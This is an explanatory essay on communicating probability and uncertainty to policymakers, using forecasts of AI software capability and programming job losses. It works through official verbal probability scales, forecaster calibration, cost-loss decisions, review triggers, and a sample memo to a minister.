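In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told their government that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed the wording, had about 65% in mind, but the chairman and his colleagues had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what odds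 they had meant when they agreed to the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned numbers to five phrases. "Probable", for example, meant about 75%. Some of his colleagues laughed at it. Others, whom he called the "poets", said it gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the words, and Kent admitted this. He soon stopped trying to get the agencies to adopt a fixed vocabulary.

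Ten years after the Yugoslav estimate, a similar misunderstanding preceded the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. American military planners put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable, and the invasion failed within three days.

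Doctors and patients have the same trouble. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews 24 studies in which people put numbers on words for medical risks. The numbers varied widely, but the average for "rare" was 10%. European medicine leaflets use "rare" for side effects that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000, so a reader who takes the word to mean 10% overestimates the risk at least a hundredfold.

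People tend to err in the other direction with "unlikely". According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for European food-safety experts, many people associate the word with things that never happen. Adding a number helps, and it helps more when the number comes first. When experimenters wrote "unlikely (20% chance)", people still leaned towards the extreme end of the range, but when they wrote "20% chance (unlikely)", the answers were spread fairly evenly around the right one.

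Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the official American terms for probability on 924 people. Readers interpreted the terms more accurately when the numerical range appeared in brackets beside each one. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes a similar experiment with 1,202 people and the terms used by NATO. Numerical ranges, with or without the words, worked better than words alone.

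*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers did the opposite. A minister who reads that large job losses are "very unlikely" will probably take this as advice to do nothing, even if the forecaster means an 8% chance, which may be high enough to act on.

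### Two official scales

Intelligence agencies now fix the meaning of their probability terms, much as Kent wanted. The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the British scale is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
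|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

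The 43% chance for the software half is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. A minister who received both assessments might think the two countries disagreed, even though their analysts had reached the same number. The 8% for the jobs half is "very unlikely" on the American scale. On the British scale it falls in the gap between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely", a little closer to the second.

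The American ranges share endpoints, so two terms apply to a 20% chance. The British ranges have gaps between them, and no term covers a chance of exactly 50%.

The adviser should write the number first. The American term "unlikely" covers both 21% and 44%, and a minister might sensibly prepare for an event at 44% but not at 21%. The UK government uses words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. That worry is reasonable, but writing "about 55%" deals with much of it. If the ministry's rules require an official term, it can follow the number in brackets, with the name of the scale.

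### How firmly the number stands

A tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An adviser who knows nothing about the two candidates in a foreign election might also give each of them a 50% chance of winning. Studying the coin for a week would not change the first estimate, but a single opinion poll might raise one candidate's chance to 80%. Analysts describe this as a difference in their confidence in the two probabilities.

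British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where they can, how to reduce it. ODNI tells American analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. For example, a busy reader could easily remember only "high" and "attack" from the sentence "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely".

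Analysts have struggled to apply confidence levels because the directive never defined them, according to a research note from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff. The note also raises the question of whether the agencies should use them at all.

A minister gains more from knowing what would change the number. The 43% combines one colleague's 70% with another's 20%, so it is far from firm. If METR reports an 80% time horizon of at least 34 hours for June 2027, the likelihood ratios the adviser has already chosen would raise the probability from 43% to about 75%. A shorter horizon would lower it to about 26%.

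The adviser should also tell the minister about the 70% and the 20%, because a combined figure hides the disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for governments under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mostly describes differing views without combining them. It says AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate sharply. It also says some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect lower employment and wages.

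A report that describes what experts disagree about and calls a forecast "plausible" gives readers information that a single percentage leaves out. But "plausible" could mean 5% or 60%, so a minister can't use it to decide how much to spend. An adviser can do better by giving the combined probability, the range of the experts' estimates and the reason those estimates differ.

### Numbers from working officials

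Officials sometimes object that government business is too messy for numerical probabilities. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, tested this objection using 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts, but the finished reports did not include them. Outside experts then checked the outcomes.

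In 94% of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Their Brier score was 0.074, while someone who gave every event the overall base rate would have scored 0.240. They also made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, the range an analyst might be expected to choose if they mainly wanted to avoid blame.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. They knew more than their numbers implied, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct most of this afterwards by making every forecast more extreme:

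New odds = (old odds)^2.2

A forecast of 75% has odds of 3 to 1. Raising 3 to the power of 2.2 gives odds of about 11 to 1, so the corrected forecast is about 92%. The typical gap between the stated probabilities and what happened fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

An adviser who applied this formula would turn the 8% chance of job losses into 0.5%, and would probably then tell the minister to ignore the risk. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations against copying the formula before studying their own forecasts. They also measured the improvement on the same forecasts they had used to fit the formula, so it might work less well on new ones.

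The excellent scores come with some reservations. About 16% of the analysts' firm predictions used words such as "could" and "might" that were too vague to translate into numbers, and about a fifth of the predictions with numbers had unclear outcomes. These gaps don't explain the result, since counting all the vague predictions as 50% raises the Brier score only to 0.097. Some questions were probably easy, such as whether either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. But *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, used 3,622 forecasts and found no evidence that easy topics explained the analysts' success.

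The forecasts were about politics, not technology, and covered no more than about a year ahead. The study therefore shows that a government office can write down probabilities and learn from the scores, but not that a similar office would be as accurate about AI in 2028.

### When a small chance is worth acting on

A forecast can be accurate but useless. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), written by a committee advising the American government, argued that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. To decide, the minister needs to know how likely the event is, what preparing would cost and what it would save.

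Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for such choices. Suppose a fruit grower can pay C to protect an orchard from frost, and that a frost would otherwise cause an avoidable loss of L. If the chance of frost is p, doing nothing costs pL on average. The grower should therefore pay for protection when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L

Suppose a retraining scheme for programmers costs $10 million, and would avert losses of $200 million if a fifth of programming jobs disappeared. The threshold is 10/200, or 5%. An 8% chance is above the threshold, so the minister should pay for the scheme, even though it will probably prove unnecessary. At 8%, the scheme saves an average of $16 million for a cost of $10 million.

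This answer depends heavily on L, which includes only the loss that the scheme would avert. Suppose the job losses would cost the country $1 billion, and we set L at $200 million by assuming that retraining prevents a fifth of that loss. If retraining prevents only a tenth, L is $100 million, the threshold rises to 10%, and a probability of 8% no longer justifies the scheme. At 8%, the scheme breaks even when L is $125 million. An adviser may spend weeks deciding between 7% and 9% without asking how many retrained programmers find new work, although that question matters more here.

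The rule also assumes that the minister wants the best result on average, which is sensible for one small scheme among many but less so when a loss would ruin the country. It assumes that the minister must decide now, and that preparing doesn't affect the chance of the event, which is true of frost but may not be of job losses.

### The argument from unequal costs

People who think AI may advance very quickly often argue that even governments that doubt this should prepare for it, because preparing too little would be a worse mistake than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues set out both this argument and the reply to it.

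If AI transforms society in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators will have to improvise. A government that began preparing in the 2020s will have trained experts and built testing facilities sooner than it needed them if the transformation happens in 2050, but they would be useful anyway.

The counterargument is that preparing too much does harm that is easy to overlook. Money spent on a speculative danger can't go to a present one. Badly designed early rules may burden small companies more than large ones, discourage open-source software and prevent people from using AI for defence. Some research projects may never start, and nobody can count them. Sarma and colleagues add that, taken to extremes, the argument for preparing can justify almost any precautionary spending.

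The cost-loss rule shows how this happens. If the feared loss is $1 trillion, the threshold for a $10 million precaution appears to be one in 100,000, and hardly anyone could be confident that the chance of the loss is lower. One precaution after another can pass the same test.

L should include only the loss that the precaution would avert, not the whole trillion dollars. If a $10 million institute would reduce a trillion-dollar loss by 0.001%, it would avert $10 million and would be worth its cost only if the disaster were certain. The argument from unequal costs is therefore strongest for precautions whose effect can be estimated. C should also include any harm the precaution does, such as delaying a useful medicine.

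### Options that survive a wrong forecast

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued in *Driving in the Dark* (2011) that defence planners should expect their predictions to fail and plan accordingly. He thought they should keep forecasting but rely on it less when buying equipment that would take decades to build and use. He advised them to shorten the time between deciding and delivering, put off decisions that can wait, prefer adaptable equipment, build more for short-term use, and keep several competing approaches going.

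A labour ministry could follow the same advice by hiring existing colleges to run short courses rather than building a new college for programmers. If the job losses came in accounting instead, the ministry could change the courses.

Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend actions that are worth taking whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Their examples for governments are building technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums for international cooperation. They contrast these with policies that make sense on only one timetable, such as strict safety requirements for the near term or a decision to wait and see about jobs. Chatham House suggests testing a policy by asking what it would lose if AI's progress levelled off.

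A robust option for the retraining scheme would be to split the spending. The ministry could pay $1 million now to design the scheme and sign provisional contracts, then decide on the other $9 million in July 2027, when METR's June reading is available. A long horizon would raise the chance of the job losses from 8% to about 12%, and a short one would lower it to about 6%. The adviser puts the chance of a long horizon at about 34%. The table shows the average net benefit, in millions of dollars.

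| Loss averted by the scheme | Spend $10 million now | Spend $1 million now, decide later | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | +6.3 | +6.3 | 0 |
| $125 million | +0.2 | +1.1 | 0 |
| $100 million | −1.8 | 0.0 | 0 |
| $50 million | −5.9 | −1.0 | 0 |

Splitting the spending is never worse than committing all of it now, and it limits the possible waste to $1 million if the reading is short. If the scheme averts $200 million, the ministry would go ahead after either reading, so waiting gains nothing. If it averts $125 million, the ministry would go ahead only after a long reading.

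The calculation assumes that a seven-month delay does no harm. If good training providers would have signed contracts with somebody else by then, the case for spending everything now is stronger. Low confidence in a probability is a reason to wait only when better information is coming and waiting does little harm.

### Triggers for a review, and their limits

An option to decide later is useful only if someone remembers to return to the decision. Advisers can therefore set a reassessment trigger, an observable event, chosen in advance, that will prompt them to review their advice. For example, Sarma and colleagues say governments should revise plans that assume slow progress if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own or automate more than half of AI research.

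They also choose a trigger that suits each policy. Security policy should respond to what AI can do, because a model that helps people design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if it isn't for sale. Governments therefore need to be able to test models before release, and should plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, since they would lose far more by being unprepared than by building testing facilities too soon.

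Governments shouldn't wait for a trigger before supporting research, training and computing infrastructure. These investments take years to pay off, and stopping and starting them with every new forecast wastes money.

Labour policy can respond to what happens in the economy, such as lost jobs or falling wages. This fits the evidence that AI's effects can lag well behind its abilities. But improving unemployment insurance or expanding retraining takes years of legislation and administration, so a government has to do this work before it sees the losses. Sarma and colleagues warn that retraining might fail anyway if AI took over many kinds of office work quickly, because there might be too few new jobs to train people for.

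Sarma and colleagues have doubts about tripwires that would trigger a policy automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were meant to stay hard for years, but no single event changed policy much. The right threshold is hard to choose beforehand, people argue about its importance when a system crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues would therefore use such indicators to organise regular assessments without committing a government to a particular response.

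This is a good reason to commit the minister to a review rather than a policy. But a promise to "keep the matter under review" is too weak, because a busy ministry can always put the review off. The adviser should write down the event, the date of the review and the response that now seems most likely. The date matters because the measurement may not be available. If METR's test has too few long tasks to give a reliable reading in 2027, the review should go ahead with whatever other evidence there is.

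For job losses, a threshold of about 5% is a reasonable compromise. Cuts caused by AI would probably come late in the two-year period, so an adviser who waits for a 10% fall by the end of 2027 may give the warning too late. A threshold of 1% could cause a false alarm whenever the economy slows a little.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers should not use estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. As with AGI, forecasters have no past cases to give them a base rate. They also lack a well-tested theory like the one astronomers use to estimate the risk of an asteroid impact. They therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and nobody can check how good that judgement is on such questions.

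Scoring forecasts doesn't help much when the probabilities are very small. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, which is a hundred times too high. On average, that error adds (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001, to the forecaster's Brier score, which is too small to notice beside the errors on ordinary questions. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%. If a precaution costs 1% of the loss it would avert, those two groups would give opposite advice.

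One answer is that a government can't avoid the question, because if it refuses to pay for that precaution, it is acting as though the chance were below 1%. But having to decide doesn't make either estimate more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates, which is close to what Sarma and colleagues recommend. They also argue that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a number that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a minister would need much better evidence to ban a kind of AI model than to offer programmers a course.

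Their objection applies less to the minister's question than to forecasts of extinction. The software half of the question can be answered from a measured trend, but the 8% for the jobs half relies largely on a guess about employers. The adviser should still give the figure, but such a guess is a better basis for spending $1 million than $10 million.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

People can react to a forecast about technology in ways that change the result, whereas a frost forecast has no effect on the frost. Moore's law, for example, became a plan for the whole chip industry because each company believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". They point out that optimistic forecasts of AI can likewise attract money and talent that speed up its development, while pessimistic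 ones may slow it down.

The part of the example claim about jobs could come true in this way. If the minister announced that a fifth of programming jobs were about to disappear, some employers might stop hiring programmers and some students might choose other subjects. Executives have already cut jobs in anticipation of AI that their companies were not yet using.

A warning can also prevent the harm it describes. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent heavily to repair software that might have misread the new date. Few serious failures followed, and people still argue about whether the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. An adviser whose warning leads to a good policy may therefore later look as if they fell for hype.

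For both reasons, the adviser should say what policy the forecast assumes. Sarma and colleagues also recommend giving conditional forecasts, because a minister can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would change that chance. The adviser could estimate the chance of the job losses if the government does nothing, if it subsidises AI, and if it taxes companies that dismiss programmers. If those chances are about the same, the minister should concentrate on helping the people who lose their jobs. Large differences would be a reason to look at prevention.

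### An answer for the minister

The answer below uses the illustrative figures from the earlier calculations and assumes that the retraining scheme would prevent $125 million of losses. It states probability and confidence in separate sentences and could fit on one page.

> **December 2026.** You asked whether, by the end of 2028, AI systems will complete a month of skilled software work unaided four times in five, and whether the country will have a fifth fewer programming jobs than it has now. The chance that AI systems will do the work is about 43% if we judge them on test tasks, and nearer 13% for projects that customers choose. There is about an 8% chance that a fifth of the jobs will go, for whatever reason, if government policy stays as it is. We have low confidence in the jobs estimate, mainly because nobody knows how quickly employers would cut staff once they had such a system.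 Reasonable views on that point alone would put the chance anywhere from 4% to 15%. We recommend spending $1 million now to design a retraining scheme and sign provisional contracts with colleges, and holding back the other $9 million. We will review this advice on 30 July 2027 and 31 March 2028, using the best evidence available if the figures we need have not appeared. At the first review, if METR's 80% time horizon for the best system released by the end of June is at least 34 hours, the chance of the job losses rises to about 12%, and we expect to recommend spending the $9 million. If it is shorter, the chance falls to about 6%, and we expect to recommend waiting. At the second review, if the country had at least 5% fewer programming jobs at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026, we will advise you on extra support for people who have lost their jobs, whether or not AI was the cause.
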